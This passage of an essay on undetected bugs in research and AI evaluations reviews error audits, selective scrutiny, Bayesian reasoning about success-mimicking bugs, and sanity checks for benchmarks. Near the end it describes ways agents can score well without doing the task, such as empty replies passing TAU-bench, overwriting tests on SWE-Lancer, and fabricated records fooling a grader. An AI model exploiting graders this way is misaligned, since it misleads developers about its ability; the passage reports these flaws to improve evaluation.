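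Brodeur considers 25% an underestimate. Only about 30% of the studies came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so the teams usually couldn't check the data cleaning. The sample also came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their code, which may lead them to write it more carefully. Only 3.6% of the teams said they had picked a paper because of a belief about whether its results would hold up, so the figure probably isn't high because teams targeted suspicious papers. There seems to be no audit of this size for evaluation code in machine learning.

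For machine learning papers, the largest counts come from AI systems that read the text. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had GPT-5 search for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. When the researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves, they confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in papers of their own, and the system caught 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be

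4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper.

Most of these mistakes are minor. Just over half are in mathematics and formulas, and only 9.3% are in tables and figures, where a wrong score would appear. The system flagged at least one mistake that might matter to a reader in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. But it didn't examine any code, so it could detect a table that disagreed with the text, but not a wrong score produced by a bug if the table and text both reported it.

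Missing information is also hard for an AI reader to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. If researchers drop unparsed replies and don't report it, their paper has the same kind of gap.

### Errors in benchmarks

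Even if a research team's own code is correct, the benchmark it uses may have flawed questions, a wrong answer key or a faulty grader. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for such flaws with a method from educational testing. If a benchmark measures one ability, models with high total scores should do better on each question than models with low ones, so a question that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones is suspicious. Experts inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the inspected questions had real flaws, though the share among all its questions would be much lower.

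They came closer to a base rate with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions and then checked its judgements. About 30 of the questions were invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and the other 28 had grading errors. On one question, for example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

An earlier revision of GSM8K had put the share of invalid questions at about 5%, but its authors had looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. To find a grading fault, a reviewer has to compare the models' replies with the marks they received, which takes longer. (A news article on the work, Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), says that 5% of benchmarks may have serious flaws, but the 5% refers to questions in this one benchmark.)

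The statistical method also relies on an expectation, because it flags questions whose results differ from a predicted pattern. If a grader randomly rejected a quarter of every model's correct answers, all the scores would fall, but strong models would still beat weak ones on each question, so the method would probably flag nothing.

### What happens to planted bugs

All these counts leave out errors that nobody found. Planting bugs avoids this problem, because the researcher knows where every bug is. Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, used a tool that makes one small change to the code at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They created 1,308 faulty versions of two learning algorithms from scikit-learn, a software library, and ran each version on nine datasets.

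| Result of the run | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| It ran, but accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed or never finished | 27% | 18% |
| Accuracy changed | 9% | 5% |

About two thirds of the bugs were silent as Leotta and colleagues define the term, meaning that they left the result unchanged. The share was slightly higher for logistic regression. The silent errors described earlier belong in the bottom row instead and were fairly rare. For every run in which accuracy changed, about three crashed or never finished, which any programmer would notice.

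But the wrong scores were often believable. Of the 799 runs in the bottom row, 349 lost less than a third of their accuracy and 112 gained accuracy. A researcher who didn't know the correct score could easily mistake many of these scores for the algorithm's normal performance.

Only 14% of the changed scores were improvements, so a random bug in a learning algorithm usually makes it look worse. This gives some protection to a researcher who hopes her new method will score well, since most bugs in it will disappoint her, but it doesn't protect her against a bug in the baseline, where a lower score makes her method look better.

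Thirteen of the bugs, or 1%, were regime-limited, meaning that they cut accuracy by at least 20 points on one dataset and by no more than 5 points on any of the others. In one of them, a plus in place of a minus changed the accuracy of logistic regression by at most 1.3 points on eight datasets but lowered it by 38 points on the ninth, where the task is to classify people by body mass index. The library's own tests missed this bug and one other of the thirteen. The true share may be higher than 1%, since a bug that looked harmless on all nine datasets could still lower accuracy on a tenth. However, the bugs were artificial one-line faults, and real programmers also make more complicated mistakes.

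### An experiment on selective scrutiny

None of these studies shows whether people are more likely to miss an error when they like or expect the result. Checking work harder when its result is unexpected or unwelcome is called *selective scrutiny*. It is hard to study in published papers, because researchers don't record the checks they decided not to run.

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested for bias in coding errors in a randomised experiment on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants had to analyse data as part of the selection process. They first read the results of six real trials of programmes that match teaching to each pupil's level. All six programmes had raised test scores, by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores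 are spread). The applicants then guessed the effect of a similar, invented programme, and over 87% of the guesses were in that range.

Each applicant received data from 480 schools in two states and estimated the programme's effect first in one state and then in the other. The data files recorded a score of 99 for pupils with no test score. A guide supplied with the files explained this, but an applicant who overlooked it would treat 99 as a real score.

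The direction of the resulting error depends on where the missing scores are. Let q₁ be the share of missing scores in the schools with the programme and q₂ the share in the other schools. If the real scores have the same average, m, in both, the programme will appear to change scores by

(q₁ − q₂) × (99 − m).

If m is 50, for example, and the share of missing scores is three percentage points higher in the schools with the programme, the programme will appear to raise scores by about 1.5 points. If the share is three points lower, the programme will appear to reduce scores by the same amount. The same mistake can therefore produce an expected or an unexpected result. Ferman and Finamor prepared the data so that the mistake produced one of each, and randomly assigned the order.

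| Estimated effect, in standard deviations | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, 99s left in | +0.15 (expected) | −0.16 (unexpected) |
| Treatment group, 99s left in | −0.16 (unexpected) | +0.15 (expected) |
| Either group, 99s removed | About 0 | About 0 |

The programme actually had almost no effect in either state. The control group's first question was therefore a Type C trap, in which the faulty estimate looks right and the correct one would be surprising.

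The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had shown on an earlier question that they could run a regression. On the first question, 7.8% of the control group noticed the 99s, compared with 8.8% of the treatment group, which got the unexpected estimate. Ferman and Finamor had preregistered this comparison, and the 1.0-percentage-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.61).

After the experiment, Ferman and Finamor realised that the second question also provided evidence. Someone who catches the error only when the estimate looks wrong would catch it on the first question in the treatment group, but not until the second in the control group. More people in the control group should therefore first notice the error on the second question. About 2.0% of them did, compared with 0.5% of the treatment group. Combining both comparisons gives a difference of 1.4 points, with a two-sided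 p-value of 0.051. Since 1.4 is about 18% of 7.8, they conclude that people are "almost 20% more likely" to detect an error that leads to an unexpected result.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the 95% interval runs from about zero to 2.8 points, or from no increase to an increase of 36%. About nine tenths of the combined estimate's weight comes from an unplanned comparison, in which the difference is between roughly eight people in one group and two in the other. The researchers had planned to use one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction, and on that basis the combined p-value is 0.028. But when all the applicants are included, even those who couldn't run a regression, the estimate falls to 1.0 points and the two-sided p-value rises to 0.12. The experiment suggests that selective scrutiny exists, but it doesn't establish how large the effect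 is.

It is much clearer that over 90% of the applicants missed the error on the first question, whichever estimate they got. By the end of the second question, anyone who had left the 99s in had seen a programme that seemed to help pupils in one state and harm them in the other. About 90% of the applicants still hadn't noticed the problem, so surprising results did very little to alert them to it, at least in this hiring test.

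Training didn't clearly protect people from the bias either. Among all the applicants, those with above-average scores on the opening questions caught the error on the first question more often than the rest (9.6% against 3.9% in the control group), but the estimated effect of an unexpected result was larger for them, at 1.4 points against 0.6. Other measures of skill mostly gave the same pattern. None of these differences is significant at the 5% level, and one of them reverses in the main sample, where applicants who knew more about evaluating programmes showed a smaller bias. The results give no reason to think that better programmers are immune to the bias, but they are too uncertain to establish that it affects them more.

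The experiment also differs from research in that the applicants had learned what to expect only a few minutes earlier and had no stake in whether the programme worked. Ferman and Finamor suggest, but didn't test, that people may also be less critical of results they want, including in placebo tests, where researchers hope to find no effect. A researcher with an unwelcome result can spend a week looking for the cause, so the difference may be larger in practice. The experiment measured only who found the error, and some applicants may have reread their code after the negative estimate and still missed the 99s.

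### Why surprising results get more attention

People can check some results more closely than others without any wishful thinking. Baker (2025), who studies earthquake engineering, advises researchers to assume that a surprising result is a bug until they have ruled out every other possibility. This is sensible, but researchers who followed only this rule would miss bugs that produce expected results. Baker also recommends testing code on problems with known solutions, which doesn't depend on surprise. The list of published corrections from Baker's research group includes three errors that affected numerical results, and readers found all three. One set of readers couldn't reproduce the figures, another wrote their own version of the analysis and got slightly different numbers, and the third noticed a discrepancy while extending the work. None of the errors changed the main conclusions.

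The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story about selective scrutiny in his 1974 speech *Cargo Cult Science*. In the 1910s, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. His answer was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the air's viscosity, its resistance to flow. According to Feynman, later measurements rose gradually. When physicists got a number well above Millikan's, they looked for a reason it might be wrong, but when they got one closer to his, "they didn't look so hard".

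The historical record supports only part of Feynman's account of Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan's value was 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, about 0.6% below the modern value of 4.803, and the main problem was the viscosity of air, as Feynman said. He was also right that physicists were slow to accept a number that contradicted Millikan's. But the accepted value didn't creep upward. Raymond Birge's influential reviews of the physical constants recommended 4.770 ± 0.005 in 1929 and 4.8025 in 1941. In between, physicists who used a separate method based on X-rays got higher values, and physicists argued openly about which method was at fault until new measurements of viscosity helped settle the question. Feynman gave no evidence that physicists had quietly thrown out high results, and published values can't show whether they did.

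Historians have found better evidence of selection in Millikan's own notebooks. Gerald Holton and Allan Franklin showed that Millikan left many drops out of his 1913 paper, although he wrote that it included all of them. Franklin recalculated the charge with the missing drops and found that leaving them out had barely changed the answer but made the measurement look more precise.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied the same habit experimentally in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that a strip of paper would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Ditto and Lopez argue that people demand more evidence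 before they accept a conclusion they don't want. But healthy students presumably don't expect to have a deficiency, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra checking came from surprise and how much from not wanting the result. The World Bank applicants had no reason to prefer either estimate, so they are a purer test of surprise, and the effect among them was small.

People's choice of checks can hide an error too. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the rule was something like "even numbers that go up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and were told each time that the set fitted. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. Only six students stated it correctly on their first attempt.

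Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) called testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes" a *positive test strategy*, and argued that it is often a good one. Let H be the cases that fit the hypothesis and T the cases that fit the true rule. A positive test exposes a wrong hypothesis with probability P(not T | H), and a test of a case outside H exposes it with probability P(T | not H). Suppose H and T each cover 10% of all cases and half of each overlaps with the other. A positive test then exposes the error 50% of the time, while a test outside H exposes it only 5/90, or about 6%, of the time. But positive tests can't expose the error when H lies entirely inside T, as it did in Wason's experiment, because they all get the predicted "yes".

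A researcher can make the same mistake with a grader by testing it only on correct answers. These tests may show that the grader is too strict, like the one that rejected "$7.00", but they can't show that it is too lenient, because a grader that passes every answer, right or wrong, will give the result she predicted each time.

### Do published errors favour the authors' hypothesis?

If researchers catch unwelcome errors more often than welcome ones, the errors left in published papers should tend to favour the results the researchers hoped to find. Nobody has measured what share of them do. Shepperd and colleagues counted contradictions without recording whom they favoured. Bianchi and colleagues sorted mistakes by where they appeared in the paper, and Brodeur describes the types of coding error without counting how many went in each direction.

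The closest evidence comes from psychology. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) wrote a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics printed beside them, and ran it on 258,105 results. Half of the papers with such results had at least one p-value that didn't match the recalculated one. One in eight had a mismatch that moved a result across the 0.05 significance threshold. Errors that crossed the threshold were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant.

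Psychologists usually hope for significant results, so this is what selective scrutiny would produce. But there are at least two other explanations. Some of the errors may be deliberate, since some psychologists admitted in a survey to rounding p-values down to get below 0.05. Journals also prefer significant results, so errors that create significance are more likely to be published even if every author checks all results equally carefully.

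Brodeur's project found a similar imbalance. When the teams reanalysed the studies' estimates, 14% lost statistical significance and only 3% gained it. This imbalance is even harder to interpret, because most of the changes came from trying other reasonable methods rather than correcting bugs, and a preference for significant results at the journals would also produce more losses than gains.

A direct measurement would need hypotheses that researchers had written down before they saw any results, and an audit that checked all of their code equally thoroughly, regardless of the results. It would also need to account for the mix of bugs before debugging, because bugs don't start out evenly split between those that help the researchers and those that hurt them. In the experiment by Leotta and colleagues, only 14% of the bugs' changes to accuracy were improvements. If half of the accuracy-changing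 bugs left in published learning algorithms raised accuracy, that would suggest that researchers had removed far more of the ones that lowered it.

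## What does an expected result say about the code?

An expected result is a reason to trust the code if broken code would probably have printed something else. Many bugs scatter results widely, so a researcher who gets the number she predicted has some evidence that her code is free of them. But a success-mimicking error produces the predicted number, so if she might have that kind of bug, getting that number should make her more suspicious.

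Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of both effects. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. A researcher has trained a model to refuse harmful requests and expects it to comply with almost none of them in a test. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the training worked and a 0.2 chance that her code has a serious bug, and she treats the two as independent. Correct code returns the expected result with probability 0.9 if the training worked and 0.1 if it didn't, so overall it does so with probability

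0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

An ordinary bug, such as one that pairs replies with the wrong requests, returns the expected result with probability 0.1, whether or not the training worked. After an expected result, the chance of a bug is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 4%,

and after an unexpected result it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.34) ≈ 40%.

Under these assumptions, she is right to check the surprising result. Suppose instead that the only bug she could have is one that mimics success, such as sending the model empty messages, and that it returns the expected result with probability 0.9 whatever the truth. The chance of a bug is then 25% after an expected result and 7% after an unexpected one, so she has more reason to check the expected result.

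| Possible bug | Bug, after expected result | Bug, after unexpected result | Training worked, after expected result | Training worked, after unexpected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 95% | 21% |
| Ordinary | 4% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Success-mimicking | 25% | 7% | 89% | 24% |

The fall from 95% to 89% looks small, but it more than doubles her remaining doubt about the training, from 5% to 11%.

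An expected result raises the chance of a bug only if buggy code would return it more often than correct code does, which here means more than 66% of the time. If the code could have either kind of bug, more than 70% of the possible bugs would have to be success-mimicking for an expected result to make a bug more likely. That seems unlikely for a typical accuracy score, since most random bugs lower it. It is more plausible for a safety test that counts harmful replies, since a broken one often reports zero.

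Even when bugs that mimic success are a minority of the possible bugs, they make up most of the bugs a researcher would miss after seeing an expected result. If they are a quarter of the possible bugs, an expected result lowers the chance of a bug from 20% to 10%, but bugs that mimic success account for three quarters of that remaining 10%.

### Repeating the test

If she runs more tests with the same code to settle the matter, a second confirmation can lower confidence in the hypothesis, as Bovens and Hartmann found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth. Confidence can fall when the same instrument confirms two different predictions of the hypothesis.

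For example, suppose we start out 50% confident that the hypothesis is true and 50% confident that the instrument is reliable. Each prediction holds with probability 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, and a bad instrument gives a positive report 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction holds. The first positive report raises confidence in the hypothesis to 57%, but a second from the same instrument lowers it to 54%. Confidence in the instrument falls to 22% and then to 9%. Even a true hypothesis would usually fail at least one of the two tests, so two passes suggest that the instrument passes almost everything. If each prediction is tested with an independent instrument, a second positive report always raises confidence in the hypothesis.

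In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as randomisers. Broken evaluation code is often consistent instead. For example, a harness that sends empty messages gives the same reassuring answer every time. Suppose that once the success-mimicking bug returns the expected result, it returns it on every later test too. After ten expected results out of ten, the chance of a bug is 48%, and after twenty out of twenty it is 73%. The researcher's belief that the training worked peaks at 91% after two tests and falls to 78% after twenty, because even a well-trained model should have failed a test or two by then.

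That conclusion depends on the 0.9. If sound training passed every test, the chance of a bug would level off at about 24%, and more tests of the same kind would not bring it down.

### Severe tests

Such cases lack what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) argues that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A severe test meets both conditions, and *severity* is the probability in the second.

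In the researcher's example, correct code would give a false hypothesis an unexpected result 90% of the time. If she allows for a success-mimicking bug, this falls to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

That is still a moderately demanding test of the training, but it is nearly worthless for testing the code, because code with this bug would return an unexpected result only 10% of the time. The bias score of zero that encouraged Anthropic's staff had the same weakness, because models that never answered the questions could also score zero.

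Mayo uses severity to criticise a popular statistical method, the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. She discusses an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend the method. It compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan makes the Bayes factor infinite, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90% and not, say, 30%, because the comparison leaves out most of the possibilities.

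A researcher who compares only "the training worked" with "the training failed" leaves out the possibility that the test is broken. Her Bayes factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9 if she assumes the code is correct, but 0.9/0.26, or about 3.5, if she allows for the bug that mimics success. She can make this correction without giving up Bayesian methods, and Mayo says she herself objects to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian inference in general.

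Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers hold that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. Mayo holds that it also depends on how the test would have behaved with data that never occurred. They disagree sharply over whether it matters that a researcher tried many analyses or stopped collecting data when she liked the result. They have less reason to disagree about bugs, because a bug that mimics success changes the probability of the observed result itself. Either approach can account for a bug only if someone has thought of it. Mayo's formal calculations assume a statistical model, and she says that the model's assumptions need separate checks.

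Severity also has technical critics. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that the measure doesn't converge as data accumulate unless its threshold changes with the sample size. This matters if severity is used as a decision rule, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that a test must be able to fail.

### Blaming the theory or the instrument

An unexpected result has a different ambiguity, which philosophers call the *Duhem–Quine problem*. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a physical hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". W. V. O. Quine later extended the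 argument to all knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

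In an evaluation, one of the assumptions is that the harness computes the intended metric. In the table above, an unexpected result lowers the chance that the training worked from 70% to 21% if no bug is possible. If an ordinary bug is possible, the chance falls only to 40%, because a bug could also explain the result.

The philosopher Jon Dorling used this kind of calculation to explain how scientists can reasonably protect a theory. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) examines his example, in which the Moon's motion disagreed with a prediction based on Newtonian theory and the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the tidal assumption 0.6. He supposed that the observation was 50 times as likely if the tidal assumption was false as if that assumption was true and the theory false. The observation then lowers the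 theory's probability only slightly, to 0.897, and the tidal assumption's to 0.003.

Mayo objects that the calculation describes a verdict without justifying it. Someone with the same degrees of belief, but with the theory and the tidal assumption swapped, would blame the theory instead. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) also finds the standard Bayesian solution question-begging, but offers another Bayesian one. Mayo argues that a failed prediction doesn't count against the theory until the assumption has passed a severe test of its own. The failed prediction doesn't show that the assumption is false either, since that also needs positive evidence. A researcher who gets a bad score from a grader she has never tested should therefore not blame the method or the grader yet.

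This problem is less hopeless than Duhem's argument can make it sound. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish the logical problem, in which every assumption is equally suspect, from the practical one, in which scientists have reasons to suspect some assumptions more than others. Scientists solve the practical problem daily. A programmer who rewrote the parser yesterday, for example, has reason to suspect it more than the rest of the code.

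Scientists try to work out whether the hypothesis or the evaluation harness is at fault only when a prediction fails. After an expected result, neither seems to be at fault, even though a false hypothesis and a broken harness can together produce that result.

### Judging the instrument by its results

When nobody knows the right answer, people may judge an instrument by whether its results look right. This reasoning is circular, because they need a good instrument to know which results are right. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He argued that no formal criterion breaks it, and that scientists escape it by negotiation, which their careers and other interests influence.

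His main case was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. Joseph Weber claimed around 1970 to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. The six could have failed because there was nothing to find or because their detectors were worse than Weber's.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argued, in replies such as *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999), that *calibration* can break the circle. Scientists calibrate an instrument by testing it on a signal they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which supports Franklin's view, describes how Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses with Weber's analysis method. The critics also ran Weber's method on their own data, in case their method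 was hiding real waves, and still found nothing.

Another problem with Weber's results was a programming error, which he admitted had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart, although a real wave would have reached both detectors at almost the same time.

Collins did not accept that calibration settled the matter by itself. According to a summary of his work on a Cardiff University website, Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the calibration. Calibration uses an artificial pulse in place of a gravitational wave, and someone has to decide that the two are alike enough. The objection is reasonable because a detector could respond to one and miss the other, but it doesn't defend a detector that misses both. An instrument's failure to detect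 an easy, known signal is strong evidence against it, stronger than success would be in its favour.

A researcher reasons in the same circle when she trusts her harness because it gave a sensible score, and then trusts the score because it came from her harness. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a positive report gives more support to an already likely hypothesis if the reason for trusting the instrument is independent of that hypothesis, whereas for an unlikely hypothesis, a reason connected with it can give more support. Hypotheses in the expected regime are mostly likely ones, which suggests that circular reasoning does the most damage there.

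### Which bugs survive

The calculations so far concern one researcher and one result. A simple model, again with illustrative numbers, shows what happens over many projects when researchers check unexpected results more carefully. Of 100 bugs, 40 give results that look as expected and 60 give unexpected ones. Checking catches 20% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| Result of the bug | Bugs at first | Caught | Survivors |
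|---|---|---|---|
| Looks as expected | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Looks unexpected | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 44 |

Of the 44 survivors, 32, or 73%, agree with expectations, although only 40% of the original bugs did. In general, if a share s of bugs look as expected, and checking catches a share c of those and d of the others, the share of survivors that agree with expectations is

s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − d)).

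If checking had caught 56% of both groups, the same number of bugs would have survived, but only 40% of them would have produced expected results. The surviving bugs therefore skew toward expected results because the two catch rates differ, and the difference in the model is very large. At the rates in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, about 8% and 9%, the share would rise only from 40.0% to 40.4%. The gap in real research may be wider, but nobody has measured it.

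The model also treats each bug as separate, but one program often has several. Suppose a new method makes no difference, but one bug subtracts 4 points from its score and another adds 3. The program prints a loss of 1 point. The researcher expected a gain, so she searches for a bug, finds the first one and fixes it. The program now prints a gain of 3 points, so she stops looking, even though fixing the bug has increased the error in her result from 1 point to 3.

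It is a mistake to use the result to decide when to stop looking for bugs. A commenter on *Error detection bias in research* described this danger and suggested fixing equal numbers of bugs in each direction. That isn't quite the right remedy, because a researcher should fix every bug she finds, and the bugs may not be evenly divided.

Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas seem to have stopped looking for errors when their measurement agreed with their theory, according to the historian Peter Galison, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They were measuring the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, and their theory predicted a value of 1. The measurement was important enough that other physicists repeated it many times, and they settled on a value of about 2.

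### The case for checking surprises

There is still a serious argument for selective scrutiny. Checking takes time, so researchers should spend it where they are most likely to find a mistake. Suppose 100 projects match the first example, and 20 of them have ordinary bugs. About 45 projects give unexpected results, including 18 of the 20 with bugs. If a full check always finds an existing bug, researchers who check these projects find one bug for every 2.5 checks. The other 55 projects contain only two bugs, so finding each one takes about 27 checks.

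When bugs mimic success, checking the expected results becomes more efficient than checking the unexpected ones. About 29 projects give unexpected results and contain two bugs, while the 71 with expected results contain 18. Finding a bug therefore takes about 15 checks among the unexpected results and about four among the expected ones.

The defence also depends on how well founded the expectation is. With ordinary bugs, an unexpected result means a 62% chance of a bug if the researcher was right to give her hypothesis a probability of 0.95, but only 31% if the evidence justified no more than 0.5. When the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, he at first measured a continuous spread of charges. He had a strong reason to suspect his equipment, because decades of experiments had found that charge comes in whole units. He moved the plates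 of his apparatus further apart and then got only whole units. The Stanford encyclopedia defends him on the ground that his apparatus had failed to reproduce what physicists already knew. A researcher with a hunch that a new training method should help by a few points has no comparable evidence for her expectation.

Evidence from psychology supports the claim that surprising results are more often wrong. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 published studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. The original studies reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, compared with 36% for the repetitions. Two members of the project wrote in PsyPost's *Review of 100 published psychology studies finds only one third are reliable* that surprising findings and findings with weaker statistical evidence were both less likely to replicate. This suggests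 that a researcher could consider the strength of the evidence as well as her own surprise.

Surprise doesn't seem to be a very reliable guide, though. A later project, SCORE, tried to replicate 164 papers in the social sciences and succeeded with about half. The figure ranges from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on how success is judged, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). According to the *Science* news article *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn’t replicate* (2026), there is no reliable way to tell in advance which findings will fail. Both projects measured whether findings held up with new data, not whether the code was correct. A finding can fail to replicate without any bug, because of chance, a small sample or a change in circumstances.

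Even where the defence holds for each researcher, it leaves a bias in the literature. Suppose 100 teams test a method that does nothing, and every team's code has a bug. Half the bugs add 5 points to the result and half subtract 5. The teams expect a gain, so they catch and fix 80% of the bugs that subtract and 20% of those that add. Fifty teams then publish the correct answer of zero, 40 publish a gain of 5 points and 10 publish a loss of 5. The average is

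(40 × 5 − 10 × 5) / 100 = 1.5 points,

for a method with no effect. If the teams had caught half of each kind, they would have fixed the same number of bugs and the average would have been zero. A reader who averages many studies usually hopes that their separate mistakes will cancel, but here more studies would only make the 1.5 points look better established.

Outsiders also tend to check surprising claims quickly, as they did when a file compressor seemed to beat BERT, but few people rerun a study that found what everyone expected. So a team that checks only its surprising results is checking the ones other people are most likely to check anyway.

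Published results shape the next team's expectations. Suppose an expected result raises the field's confidence in a hypothesis from 70% to 89%, as in the success-mimicking example. If another team then gets an unexpected result from code that might have an ordinary bug, it should put the chance of a bug at 54% instead of 40%. If the first result came from a broken test, the second team will reasonably doubt its own code more, even when that code is correct.

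## Which sanity checks expose a broken evaluation?

Researchers can check a harness even when its scores aren't surprising. They can work out what score it should give if the method did nothing, or if their claim were false, and then run that case. This check is useful because they can know the right result in advance without knowing how good the real method is. If an agent that does nothing scores 38%, a new agent's 40% is poor evidence of ability, even if its developers predicted 40%.

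### Agents that do nothing

In some of TAU-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the benchmark passes it if the database stays unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. Because these tasks make up 38% of the airline set, the empty agent outscores an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Such tasks make up 6% of the retail set.

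Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't fix this. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and fails 31. An agent that correctly refused in 8 of the 19 and completed 10 of the 31 would score 36%, less than the do-nothing agent. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show the difference.

Other trivial agents expose faults that a do-nothing agent would miss. One that prints the entire database in its reply passes another 2% of the airline tasks, because the grader only checks whether the reply contains certain text. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests.

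Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks and seven had flawed grading. One item on the checklist is whether a benchmark's developers report the score of a trivial agent. The developers of TAU-bench, SWE-Lancer, SWE-bench Verified, BIRD, Cybench and MLE-bench did not report one.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran similar checks on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download simulated trade records from a service that returns faults and duplicates, clean the records, and submit them with a log of its work. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In separate tests of the grader, an empty submission with a tidy log scored 64.8, and a set of invented records scored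 98.7, the same as the correct records.

There were two causes. The scaffold itself retried failed downloads and removed duplicates, which left the model little to do. The grader checked the format and the agent's description of its own work, but never compared the records with the true ones. Correcting the grader alone left every model tied, because the scaffold had done the same work for all of them. When Zhang and colleagues corrected both, the F1 scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to 0 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B). They concede that the new version may give a weak model zero just for failing to copy a long list of records.

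They had also preregistered a stress test of the models. The original grader's results matched their prediction, but the effect disappeared when they graded the same runs against the true records. This is a rare case in which a faulty grader's results clearly agree with a preregistered prediction. There is no sign that the agreement delayed the discovery, since the same team found the fault by auditing its own grader.

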